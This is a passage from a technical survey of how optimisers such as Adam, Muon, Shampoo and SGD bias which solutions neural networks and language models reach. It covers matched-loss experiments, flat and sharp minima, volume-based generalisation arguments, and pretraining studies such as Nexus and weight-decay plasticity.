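The ordering can reverse if the dimensions are unequal. Suppose the class means vary more along some coordinates than others, and the test noise is large along those same coordinates. The best boundary then gives less weight to the noisy coordinates. Row-normalised descent does not reduce their weight, while Adam evens out all the coordinates, which helps in this case.

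Kim and colleagues work out when Adam overtakes for training on the class means alone, without noise. Let the class means have variances $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_d$ with an average of 1, and let the noise variance along coordinate $a$ be $(1-\lambda)+\lambda\gamma_a$. At $\lambda=0$ the noise is equal in all coordinates, and at $\lambda=1$ it has the same pattern as the class means. If the variances are uneven enough, Adam has the higher accuracy once $\lambda$ exceeds

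$$\lambda_c=\frac{\pi/(2q^2)-1}{b-1},$$

where $q$ is the average of $\sqrt{\gamma_a}$ and $b$ is the average of $\gamma_a^2$. In an invented case where a tenth of the coordinates have variance 5.5 and the rest 0.5, $\lambda_c$ is about 0.48.

Applying the same random rotation to all inputs removes Adam's advantage. The rotation doesn't change the distances between examples, the relation between signal and noise, or the accuracy of row-normalised descent. But Adam rescales each coordinate separately, and after the rotation the noisy directions no longer line up with the coordinates. In simulations with 30 random data sets, row-normalised descent was better on all 30 at $\lambda=0.25$, and Adam was better on all 30 at $\lambda=1$. After rotation, row-normalised descent was better on all 30.

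If the directions of the test noise are random relative to those of the class means, row-normalised descent still gives higher accuracy than Adam, however uneven the noise is. This theorem assumes that each optimiser's weights converge in direction and that the class means do not concentrate in a few directions. If the variances of the class means follow a power law, the exponent must be below 1. Kim and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.93 to 0.99 for the internal representations of three language models, just inside this limit.

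The theorems concern a linear classifier, which could at most represent the last layer of a language model. Gronich and Vardi describe a regime where the starting point decides the limit, but a constant learning rate does not put Adam in that regime for a linear classifier, so their finding does not undermine the comparison with Adam. The comparison with Muon is less secure because it assumes exact orthogonalisation, and Wu and colleagues' result suggests that a practical Muon run would eventually leave the spectral solution.

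Kim and colleagues also tested the ordering on the last layer of a language model with 58 million weights. They reset that layer and trained it for 22,000 steps with the rest of the model frozen. Row-normalised descent reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss) of 28.65 on held-out text, compared with 28.70 for Muon and 28.72 for Adam. The order was the same in all five repetitions and in a model with 134 million weights, but the differences were below 0.3%. Each run stopped after the same number of steps, rather than at the same training loss, so row-normalised descent may have done better only because it lowered the loss faster.

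## What experiments show about neural networks that fit their training data equally well

To find out whether an optimiser selects better solutions or is merely faster, an experiment has to compare models that fit their training data equally well. In such comparisons, networks with the same training loss can rely on different features and make different predictions for individual inputs. The size of these differences, and sometimes which optimiser performs better, depends on the task and on how carefully the experimenters tuned each optimiser.

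### The case against Adam and what tuning did to it

For some years the best-known result of this kind counted against Adam. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, began with a constructed problem for linear models with the squared loss. The first feature of every example is its label, +1 or −1, and the next two features always equal 1. Each example also has private features that no other example shares: one if the label is +1 and five if it is −1. Both gradient descent and Adam fit the training set exactly. With 60 positive and 40 negative examples, they end up here:

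| Optimiser | Weight on the label feature | Weight on each constant feature | Score of a new positive example | Score of a new negative example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.97 | 0.013 | 0.99 | −0.94 |
| Adam | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Like sign descent, Adam gives all the weights the same size, so the two constant features together outweigh the informative one. The trained model labels every new example positive, including the negative ones.

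Wilson and colleagues then compared optimisers on four tasks with real data, running each configuration five times. They tuned the initial learning rate and its decay separately for each optimiser and left the other settings at their defaults. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had a test error of 7.65%. The best adaptive method, a relative of Adam called RMSProp, had 9.60%. But SGD also had the lower final training error, so this result doesn't isolate a difference in generalisation.

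Their two experiments on parsing, the recovery of a sentence's grammatical structure, are more relevant. For one parser, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst perplexity on held-out sentences. For the other, Adam without learning-rate decay fitted the training data best but did notably worse on held-out sentences than tuned Adam. Well-tuned runs of that second parser differed little, with a best held-out score of 91.24 for SGD and 91.11 for Adam. Adam reached 91.11 after 6 passes through the data, while SGD took 18 to reach the same score.

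The stability constant $\varepsilon$ in Adam's divisor, $\sqrt v+\varepsilon$, where $v$ is the average squared gradient, was one of the settings left at its default. If two weights have $\sqrt v$ equal to 0.001 and 0.1, then at the usual $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ Adam divides their gradients by numbers that differ by a factor of 100. At $\varepsilon=10$ the divisors are nearly equal, 10.001 and 10.1, and with a suitably larger learning rate Adam becomes almost the same as gradient descent with momentum.

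Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, concluded that a fully tuned Adam should never do worse than momentum, because Adam can be set to behave like momentum. In their experiments, the popular adaptive methods never did worse. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) reports that SGD's advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared in replications that also tuned $\varepsilon$. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) constructs a problem on which adaptive methods generalise better than non-adaptive ones.

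So the 2017 ranking has not held up. Whether the update rule matters is a separate question, because tuning $\varepsilon$ may have closed the gap by turning Adam into something close to momentum. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, varied the rule continuously. In their version of Adam, the step for each weight is

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{(v+\varepsilon)^p},$$

where $m$ is the average gradient. Setting $p=0$ gives roughly momentum and $p=1/2$ roughly Adam. They compared runs at matched training loss. The effects of the learning rate then largely vanished, but different values of $p$ still distributed the updates differently among the weights.

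They also trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a data set with 100 classes. A larger $p$ further lowered the loss on most examples but could raise it on the worst-fitted ones, and it changed which examples were fitted worst. The average training loss does not show these differences, because an average of 0.1 can mean a loss of 0.1 on every example, or a loss of 10 on one example in a hundred and zero on the rest.

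### Training data with a misleading cue

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for Adam. Its theory concerns a small network separating two classes of points in the plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent.

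Gradient descent learns the straight boundary. For many hidden units, the high and low clusters' contributions to the gradient partly cancel, leaving only a small vertical component. Sign descent ignores the size of each component, so some of its hidden units end up pointing diagonally and the boundary bends. With 5,000 training examples and comparable training losses, Adam also learned a bent boundary, but its test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

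The gap was much larger when the training data contained an easy cue that failed on the test data. In one task, each image showed either a handwritten 0 with a red patch in the corner, or a 1 or 2 with a green patch. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer network with each optimiser until its loss reached 0.005, then tested it on images with the colours swapped.

In a second task, the network had to tell cars from trucks, and a handwritten digit above each picture matched the right answer 95% of the time. A third task used 50-bit strings whose labels followed a complicated rule on eight of the bits and had a correlation of 0.9 with one other bit.

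| Task | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch | Accuracy with colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Cars and trucks with a digit | Accuracy on the worst group of test images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same, last layer retrained on balanced data | Accuracy on the worst group of test images | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Strings of 50 bits | Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

The patch and bit-string comparisons are the most informative because they compare networks with matched training loss. In the vehicle task, when the digit contradicted the picture, both networks almost always classified by the digit. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised the accuracy of both, so they had learned something about vehicles that their original last layers did not use, and the Adam network had learned more.

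These gaps might shrink with more tuning, as the CIFAR-10 gap did. For the vehicle task, Vasudeva and colleagues report a single initial learning rate for each optimiser. They also found Adam better on four standard benchmarks with misleading cues, but on the two image benchmarks they tried several settings for Adam and used fixed ones for SGD.

The same mechanism can explain both the patch results and the 2017 results on the constructed problem, though they seem to contradict each other. Adam spreads weight over more features than gradient descent does. The extra features were useless in the constructed problem, but they were the digits themselves in the patch experiment. Vasudeva and colleagues accept that a preference for simple features can help when the test data resemble the training data.

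### Forgetting earlier tasks

The choice of optimiser can also affect how much of an old task a network retains while it learns a new one. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) used SGD, AdamW or Shampoo to train a network with one hidden layer on three tasks in turn. Each task used the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately, whereas Shampoo multiplies the gradient by matrices that also account for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others.

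Pascanu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, gave all three optimisers the same starting weights each time, and tuned each one separately. They used the test error to decide when to stop training on each task. At the end, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average test results over the three tasks. Their hidden layers also used fewer dimensions to represent the images.

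According to the proposed explanation, gradient descent overshoots and has to correct itself because it updates each weight as if the others were fixed. These wasted movements spread a task over more of the network than it needs. A more compact representation would leave more room for the next task. Pascanu and colleagues attribute Shampoo's advantage to less forgetting, but an average over tasks doesn't by itself show whether the network retained old tasks better or learned each one better in the first place.

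A second experiment shows forgetting more directly. A network learned to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through the data for each pair. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it also forgot, but kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help. Both experiments used small networks on digits, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

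An optimiser can also be designed to leave many weights near zero, so that they can be deleted afterwards. It multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to each weight $w$ by $|w|^\beta$ for some $\beta>0$, so small weights hardly move. The linear model described earlier, whose weights are squares of trainable numbers, has the same bias with $\beta=1$ when the steps are very small. A designer can therefore build a preference into either the optimiser or the way the model is written. Changing the optimiser is more practical for someone who fine-tunes an existing model and cannot change its design.

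### Forecasts with the same error

In all these experiments, a suitable test could still show which network was better. *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem where the models have almost the same test error. The task is to predict the next day's volatility of S&P 500 stocks, a measure of how much their prices move, from its past values. The researchers trained four kinds of network with each of three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon), and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each of the 12 combinations. They then ran each combination with 13 random seeds and tested it on 564,795 held-out observations.

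Only 7 of the 66 possible comparisons between combinations showed a statistically significant difference in mean error. All the networks had higher errors than a linear model with hand-chosen weekly, monthly and quarterly averages.

Networks with equal errors made different forecasts. For the simplest network, a multilayer perceptron, the typical distance between predictions was 0.040 for two Adam runs, 0.012 for two Muon runs, and 0.054 for an Adam run and a Muon run. To rule out chance differences, Cortesi and colleagues also trained networks from identical starting weights on identical batches. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser moved the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times further than repeating either optimiser's run. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer.

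In these matched runs, the predictions of models trained with two different optimisers differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error. The sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it, so the test set gives little basis for choosing between them. Models with such similar errors can still make different predictions because most of the error comes from movements that no model can predict. If two models have equal errors and their predictions differ by 17% of the typical error, averaging their predictions reduces the squared error by only about 0.7%.

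The choice can still matter to someone who acts on the forecasts. Cortesi and colleagues formed portfolios from stocks ranked by predicted volatility. The portfolios based on two perceptrons' forecasts had nearly the same return relative to risk before trading costs (Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411), but one required replacing 16.3% of the portfolio each day and the other 10.5%.

### Fitting the examples without finding the rule

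The largest gap between training and test performance appears on problems with an exact rule. In *LLM-ERM*, Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with more than a billion weights from scratch on 200 labelled examples per task. In one task, the label is the parity of the bits at ten fixed positions in a string, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The paper calls its baseline SGD, but the optimiser was AdamW.

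The alternative was a search over short programs. Singhal and colleagues showed 100 of the examples to GPT-5, asked for a Python function that explained them, and kept the candidate with the fewest errors on the other 100. They normally allowed five attempts. The transformers fitted all their training examples on every task. The table shows accuracy on new inputs of length 50:

| Rule | Transformer | Program search |
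|---|---|---|
| Parity of all positions | 50.0% | 100% |
| Parity of ten fixed positions | 50.6% | 100% |
| Palindrome or not | 49.4% | 100% |
| Prime number or not | 89.9% | 100% |
| Prime or not, when no number ends in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8 | 57.0% | 100% |
| Parity computed from a SHA-256 hash | 50.3% | 50.0% |

The transformer's apparent success with primes came mostly from using the last digit. On a balanced test set, a rule based only on the last digit is about 80% accurate, and the transformer's accuracy fell to 57% when that clue was removed.

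The problem with parity arose even though the examples contained enough information to identify the rule. There are about 10 billion ways to choose ten positions out of 50, and a wrong choice matches each label with probability of about one half. The chance that any wrong choice fits even 100 examples is about $10^{10}\times2^{-100}$, or less than one in $10^{20}$. ERM over the parity rules on ten positions would therefore almost certainly find the right one.

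Gradient training has trouble with parity because a partly correct rule predicts no better than a completely wrong one. On random inputs, a model that uses nine of the right positions and one wrong one is correct exactly half the time, the same as a model that uses none of the right positions. A gradient averages over examples, and for parity these averages hardly depend on which positions are right. Singhal and colleagues study a simplified form of SGD that updates one weight at a time on fresh examples. They prove that, at a fixed batch size, the number of steps it needs to beat chance grows at least in proportion to the number of possible rules.

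The bound does not cover training with AdamW or repeated passes through the data, but experiments with more data are consistent with it. A transformer with 76 million weights stayed near chance on the ten-position parity after 1,000 passes through 100,000 examples. Pretrained models fine-tuned on 200 examples also scored near chance on such tasks.

A description-length bound applies to an exhaustive search for the shortest program that fits all the examples. If the rule can be written as a Python program of 100 characters, the program found from 100,000 examples has an error rate of at most 0.5%, with 95% confidence. However, the search might have to test up to $128^{100}$ programs, and with 200 examples the bound is 2.5, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. GPT-5's success therefore needs a different explanation. The check on fresh examples provides part of it, because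 if one of five candidates makes no errors on 100 fresh examples, its error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence.

The rest depends on what GPT-5 had already learned. In one recorded run, it tried simple heuristics, then switched to linear algebra on bits and recovered the ten positions. That prior learning makes the comparison with a transformer trained from scratch unequal. It also doesn't help with the hash, which has a short program too but provides no clues to guide a search for that program.

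### Flat and sharp minima

One of the oldest explanations for differences between solutions is the shape of the training loss around them. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply when the weights change a little, and flat if it does not. The usual measure of sharpness is $\lambda$, the largest curvature in any direction, which equals the top eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Moving the weights a small distance $r$ in the direction of largest curvature raises the loss by about $\lambda r^2/2$.

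Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima generalise better because fewer digits are needed to specify the weights where the loss is flat. The theory gained influence because it seemed to explain why models trained on small batches often generalise better than models trained on large ones. Small batches give noisy gradients, and on this account the noise moves the weights out of narrow minima. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments by Nitish Keskar and colleagues in which larger batches led Adam to sharper minima. But a larger batch also means fewer steps per pass through the data, so batch size is not the only difference in such comparisons.

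Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that one can make a minimum sharper without changing the function the network computes. For example, a network with two weights might output $a\cdot\max(0,bx)$ and be trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1. For positive weights, the loss is $(ab-1)^2$, and the largest curvature at any minimum is $2(a^2+b^2)$.

| Weights $(a,b)$ | Function for positive $x$ | Largest curvature |
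|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $x$ | 4 |
| (10, 0.1) | $x$ | 200 |

Both settings make the same predictions on every input, so they generalise equally well, yet one is 50 times sharper. This is a stronger objection to using the largest curvature than to the description-length argument, because in the second setting $b$ needs ten times more precision and $a$ ten times less, so the total number of digits stays about the same. In networks that normalise their activations, scaling up all the weights in a layer can also make the minimum look flatter without changing the function.

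Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains for flatness directly. It looks for weights $w$ with a low value of

$$\max_{\|e\|\le\rho}L_S(w+e),$$

the highest training loss within a distance $\rho$. In practice it takes a small step uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. With $\rho=0.1$, the highest nearby loss in the example is about 0.02 for the weights (1, 1) and about 1 for (10, 0.1), so SAM would distinguish between two identical functions. Pascanu and colleagues report that SAM has nevertheless worked better than adding a penalty for sharpness to the loss. Its benefit may come partly from the path it takes through the weights, and its success does not prove that sharpness causes poor generalisation.

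The step size also affects sharpness. Near a minimum, a step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement along the most sharply curved direction by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. The weights can therefore settle there only if $\lambda<2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$ the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the weights (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

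Cortesi and colleagues tested whether this kind of limit was active in their networks. They continued training an SGD-trained perceptron with a step size ten times smaller. The largest curvature rose from about 29 to 85 while the loss kept falling. In a control run with the old step size, the curvature stayed at about 29. The step size had therefore caused the earlier flatness, and the weights had not yet settled into a minimum. Networks trained with adaptive optimisers responded differently, and some configurations hardly responded.

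As of 2026, flatness looks like a useful clue in some settings and an unreliable one in others. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues that flatter minima can go with better results on data like the training data. On different data, flatness may predict nothing, or flatter minima may do worse. Vasudeva and colleagues also cite a finding that SGD reaches flatter minima than Adam. If it did so in the patch experiment too, the flatter solution relied more on the patch.

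### Whether most solutions generalise

According to a rival account, the optimiser matters much less, because most weight settings that fit real data in large networks also generalise, so any reasonable procedure will find a good one. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 using a method called guess and check. They drew random weights until a network fitted the training data, then measured its performance on new data.

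The method is impractical at ordinary scale. If random networks sorted images into two classes as if by coin toss, about one network in a million would label 20 images correctly, and about one in $10^{30}$ would label 100 correctly. Burla and Livni explain that Chiang and colleagues therefore used simplified data sets and indirect methods. The results from Chiang and colleagues support the idea in those settings but cannot establish it for networks of practical size.

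Two theoretical papers from 2026 test the idea in other ways. Partly in response to it, Burla and Livni constructed a convex problem in which all models close to the lowest training loss overfit. Guess and check fails on this problem while SGD succeeds, so the idea cannot be true of every learning problem.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that this is true of fully connected ReLU networks. The main condition is that a much smaller network could also fit the data. Suppose a network of width 10 is enough and the learner uses one of width 1,000. The large network can copy the small one with 10 units in each layer and switch off the other 990 with strongly negative biases. Most of the weights attached to the inactive units can then take any value. Of about a million weights per layer, only some 11,000 have to stay close to particular values.

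The proof compares volumes in the space of weights. A network with a population risk above $t$ fits $n$ examples with probability at most $e^{-tn}$, so poor networks that fit become rare as data accumulate. The copies of the small network fit however large $n$ is. If $k$ weights must each stay within a fraction $1/q$ of their range, the copies fill a share $q^{-k}$ of the whole space. The risk of a randomly drawn network that fits is then, with high probability, at most about

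$$\frac{k\ln q}{n}.$$

With ten such layers and $q=1{,}000$, this falls below 1 at about 760,000 examples. If all the weights had to be fixed, it would take about 69 million. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024 for weights restricted to a discrete set of values, and Madhow and Wang extend it to continuous weights and to noisy labels. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the noisy-label bound is of order $W\epsilon$ for a network of width $W$, so at width 1,000 it is vacuous even when only 1% of the labels are wrong.

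If most solutions that fit the training data generalise, as the volume account holds, we should expect well-tuned optimisers to reach similar accuracy on ordinary image tests. An explanation based on the optimiser's bias requires the further assumption that different optimisers' biases happen to lead to equally good solutions. The volume account also fits the random-label experiments, because no small network explains random labels and there is no large volume of good solutions to find.

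The patch experiment is harder to explain if optimisers return typical solutions, because both optimisers should then have relied on the patch to the same degree. Instead, their accuracies differed by almost 20 percentage points. The bent boundary found by sign descent and the straight one found by gradient descent explain this difference directly. The stock forecasts also suggest that the choice of optimiser affects the solution, since changing only the optimiser moved the predictions further than repeating a run did. Both explanations are compatible with differences between optimisers that leave the test error unchanged.

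On parity, the two accounts lead to opposite predictions. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of ten units can compute the parity of ten bits by adding them up and applying a zigzag function to the sum. Madhow and Wang's theorem therefore applies, and a random network that fits enough examples will almost always have learned the rule. The amount of data this takes grows only moderately with the size of the network, whereas the lower bound for gradient training grows with the number of possible rules, which is in the billions. Nobody can carry out the random draw, and the theorem does not cover transformers. But for fully connected networks, it implies that if gradient training fits enough examples without finding the rule, the resulting network is a rare exception among those that fit.

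## Language models with the same pretraining loss

The networks in most of these experiments could fit every training example. Language models have little opportunity to do that, because they are usually pretrained on each text about once. Their training loss is therefore a good guide to their loss on new text from the same source. It is harder to tell whether two models with the same loss on such text are equally good at other things.

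### One pass through the data

The training loss that developers plot during pretraining is the loss on each batch just before the model updates on it. If each batch is a fresh draw from the data distribution, this loss estimates the population risk, because the current weights have not been trained on those examples. The same is true in one pass of stochastic gradient descent on a convex problem. Duplicates weaken the argument, because the model has already trained on the first copy of a web page when it reaches the second.

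The finished model's loss can be somewhat lower on its training text than on new text. But a model with 1.5 billion weights and 30 billion training tokens has 20 tokens per weight, so it can memorise only a small part of the text, and non-vacuous generalisation bounds become possible.

### When the text runs out

The generalisation gap returns when developers run out of new text and reuse the text they have. From the second pass on, the model has already trained on the text in each batch, so the training loss no longer estimates the population risk.

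In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues fixed the training set at 200 million tokens and allowed unlimited computation. More passes and larger models lowered the loss on held-out text at first, but eventually led to overfitting. They countered this with stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. At the best setting, about 30 times the usual one, the held-out loss kept falling as the models grew. Their best recipe also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that this recipe needs about a fifth as much text as the baseline to reach the same loss.

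### The same probabilities, computed differently

In image classification, the optimiser's implicit bias selects among models with equal training loss but different population risk. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that in single-pass pretraining, the models it selects among also have nearly the same population risk. They provided the first systematic evidence that such models can differ in usefulness even when they share an architecture.

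Liu and colleagues used masked language models, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides. The training text came from simple artificial generators, so they could compute the true probability of every token and therefore the lowest possible loss. They could also generate unlimited text, which ruled out overfitting.

One generator was a random grammar, and the test tasks were to predict hidden grammatical categories in its sentences. To measure what a model had learned, Liu and colleagues froze it and trained only a linear classifier on its internal representations. The lowest possible pretraining loss was 3.196.

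| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer, training with an added objective meant to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table in the last row contains the exact probabilities, unlike the lookup table described earlier, which memorises examples. No model can have a lower population risk, yet the table's representations were the least useful of the three. This can happen because the pretraining loss depends only on the probabilities a model produces, while a classifier trained on the model's internal representations depends on how the model arrives at those probabilities.

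The last two models are artificial and prove only that a gap is possible. In two comparisons closer to normal practice, larger models were up to 6.9 points more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off.

Liu and colleagues link these gains to flatness, which they measure by the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. On a third task, the normally trained transformer had a sum of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the deliberately harmed one. Liu and colleagues also prove that, if the set of minimisers is smooth, stochastic gradient descent with very small steps drifts along it towards flatter minimisers. The drift comes from gradient noise, which disappears when a classifier fits every label exactly. But text is partly unpredictable, so each batch keeps moving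 a language model's weights even at the lowest possible loss.

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real text, and models probably stop well above it. The experiments therefore did not show whether the effect matters in ordinary pretraining.

### A minimum that all sources share

In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in pretraining on real text. A pretraining corpus combines many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code, and the training loss is an average over them. The weights that minimise this average may be close to the best weights for every source, or they may be a compromise that is far from the best weights for any single source. The training loss can be the same in both cases.

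A simple model shows why the difference could matter. Suppose the loss on each source is the squared distance from that source's best weights, plus a constant. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the best weights across sources, and let $K$ be the number of sources in training. The expected loss on a new source, drawn in the same way as the others, then exceeds the expected training loss by

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{K}.$$

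If all sources share the same best weights, $\sigma^2=0$ and the excess is zero. If $\sigma^2=1$, the excess is 1 with two sources and 0.04 with fifty. This is an ordinary generalisation gap in which each source counts as one example. The argument therefore applies to a benchmark only if its questions resemble a new source drawn in the same way as the pretraining sources.

Finding each source's best weights at every step would take far too much computation, so Chen and colleagues use a substitute. Where the average loss is lowest, the gradients of the sources sum to zero, but each one can still be large. Large gradients that cancel indicate that the sources pull the weights in different directions. Nexus therefore tries to keep the gradients pointing the same way during training:

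1. Copy the model.
2. Take a small step of fixed size on the copy for each of several small batches in turn.
3. Treat the copy's total displacement as the gradient, and pass it to AdamW to update the original model.
4. Reset the copy and repeat.

The order of the batches creates the effect. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the gradients of two batches, rescaled to length 1, and let $\gamma$ be the size of the inner step. The second gradient is computed after the first step, so the displacement is proportional to

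$$u_1(w)+u_2\big(w-\gamma u_1(w)\big)\approx u_1(w)+u_2(w)-\gamma J_2(w)\,u_1(w),$$

where $J_2$ is the matrix of derivatives of $u_2$. Averaged over the two possible orders, the last term is approximately $-\frac{\gamma}{2}\nabla\langle u_1,u_2\rangle$. The update therefore lowers the loss and also increases the similarity of the two gradients. The approximation treats the matrices of derivatives as symmetric, which is not exactly true.

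In practice Nexus compares batches rather than whole sources, but two successive batches often come from different sources. Nexus needs memory for the copy but almost no extra computation.

### What Nexus changed

Chen and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters with and without Nexus, using the same AdamW settings. The table shows results for the largest model under two learning-rate schedules. The first holds the rate constant for most of the run and then lowers it, and the second lowers it gradually along a cosine curve. GSM8K and MATH500 contain mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains programming tasks.

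| Measure | AdamW, constant then falling | Nexus, constant then falling | AdamW, cosine | Nexus, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss on held-out text | 1.606 | 1.602 | 1.526 | 1.528 |
| Loss on out-of-distribution text | 1.302 | 1.290 | 1.255 | 1.250 |
| Loss on GSM8K | 1.259 | 1.227 | 1.212 | 1.169 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 44% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| MATH500 accuracy | 32% | 40% | 32% | 41% |
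| HumanEval accuracy | 43% | 47% | 56% | 54% |
| Average accuracy on eight benchmarks | 37.1% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 43.4% |

With the first schedule, Nexus lowered the loss on out-of-distribution text by 0.012 and raised GSM8K accuracy by 15 percentage points, while the pretraining loss hardly changed. The average accuracy gain grew with model size, from 0.8 points at 130 million parameters to 3.2 points for the largest model.

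The 15-point difference is the least reliable part of this result, because with the cosine schedule AdamW alone reached 60% on GSM8K and Nexus did slightly worse. The losses are more consistent. Under both schedules, the largest Nexus model had a lower loss than its AdamW counterpart on all eight benchmarks, by about 0.03 on average. This difference is small but fairly convincing, and the models had nearly equal pretraining loss.

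The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Chen and colleagues estimated the best weights for each benchmark by continuing to train on it. For GSM8K, the benchmark with the largest gain in accuracy, Nexus brought the weights only 3% closer to the estimated best ones, and the similarity between the pretraining and GSM8K gradients fell from 0.037 to 0.033.

Raising the inner step size from 0.1 to 0.4, which strengthens the push towards similar gradients, made gradients more similar both within the pretraining text and between that text and out-of-distribution text. But the pretraining loss rose to 1.622, and average accuracy fell back to 37.7%.

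### How much of a benchmark difference is noise

Small models often score close to chance, and differences between two training runs can then be random. In *Muon Meets Mamba*, Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026) trained two 130-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each, using Mamba-2, an alternative to the transformer architecture. One run used AdamW throughout, and the other used Muon for one group of weight matrices. The Muon run had the lower held-out loss, 2.885 compared with 2.903.

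That advantage did not carry over to seven standard benchmarks. Muon averaged 42.0% accuracy and AdamW 41.7%, and AdamW scored higher on three of the seven. The standard errors that Battalov and colleagues report for each task imply a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference between the averages, if the scores are independent. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, the two models scored 49.3% and 51.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the standard errors do not include variation between runs.

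The gain of 0.8 points for the smallest Nexus model is therefore hard to distinguish from noise. The larger gains are also somewhat uncertain. All the mathematics and programming scores that Chen and colleagues report are whole percentages, which suggests samples of about 100 questions. On a sample of that size, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points.

### A higher loss before fine-tuning, a better model after it

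Developers rarely use a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the tasks it will perform. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the pretraining settings that give the lowest loss also give the best model after fine-tuning.

They varied only the weight decay during pretraining. At each step AdamW subtracts a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of every weight, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, usually 0.1. They then fine-tuned each model on six sets of reasoning problems, which included mathematics and medical questions. The clearest case is a model with 1.5 billion weights that trained on 210 billion tokens:

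| Weight decay | Pretraining loss on held-out text | Average accuracy on five benchmarks before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% | Worst of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% | Best of the three |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% | Better than 0.1 |

Of these three models, the one with the lowest pretraining loss performed worst after fine-tuning. This reversal is a stronger result than a difference between models with equal loss. Before fine-tuning, the model with a weight decay of 1.0 was well behind on both loss and benchmark accuracy.

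The reversal did not occur in every series. In four others, with 20 training tokens per weight, the best weight decay for the pretraining loss was between 0.5 and 1.0, and the best value for fine-tuning was 1.0. For the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the same value was best for both pretraining loss and fine-tuning, although Han and colleagues tried only three values. In most series, models with a lower pretraining loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning.

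Han and colleagues offer several possible explanations. With stronger weight decay, linear classifiers trained on the model's internal representations were more accurate, and the gap between its loss on new text and on its training text was smaller. They describe these findings as correlations. Because only weight decay varied, the experiment shows that it caused the improvement, but not how. They also caution that the benefit may not outweigh a much higher pretraining loss in larger models or longer runs.

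### Losses that differ by a constant

All these findings suggest that the training method affects models in ways that do not show up in the average loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, found a much smaller effect when they compared losses on individual pieces of text.

They call two models invariant in this sense if, for any two held-out tokens $d$ and $d'$,

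$$\ell(w,d)-\ell(w,d')=\ell(w',d)-\ell(w',d').$$

Equivalently, one model's loss is lower than the other's by the same amount on every token.

Real models satisfy this only approximately, so Zhang and colleagues measure how close they come. They divide about 21 million held-out tokens into 20,480 batches and compute each model's average loss on every batch. They then calculate the concordance correlation coefficient of the two lists after subtracting each model's overall mean:

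$$r=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)}.$$

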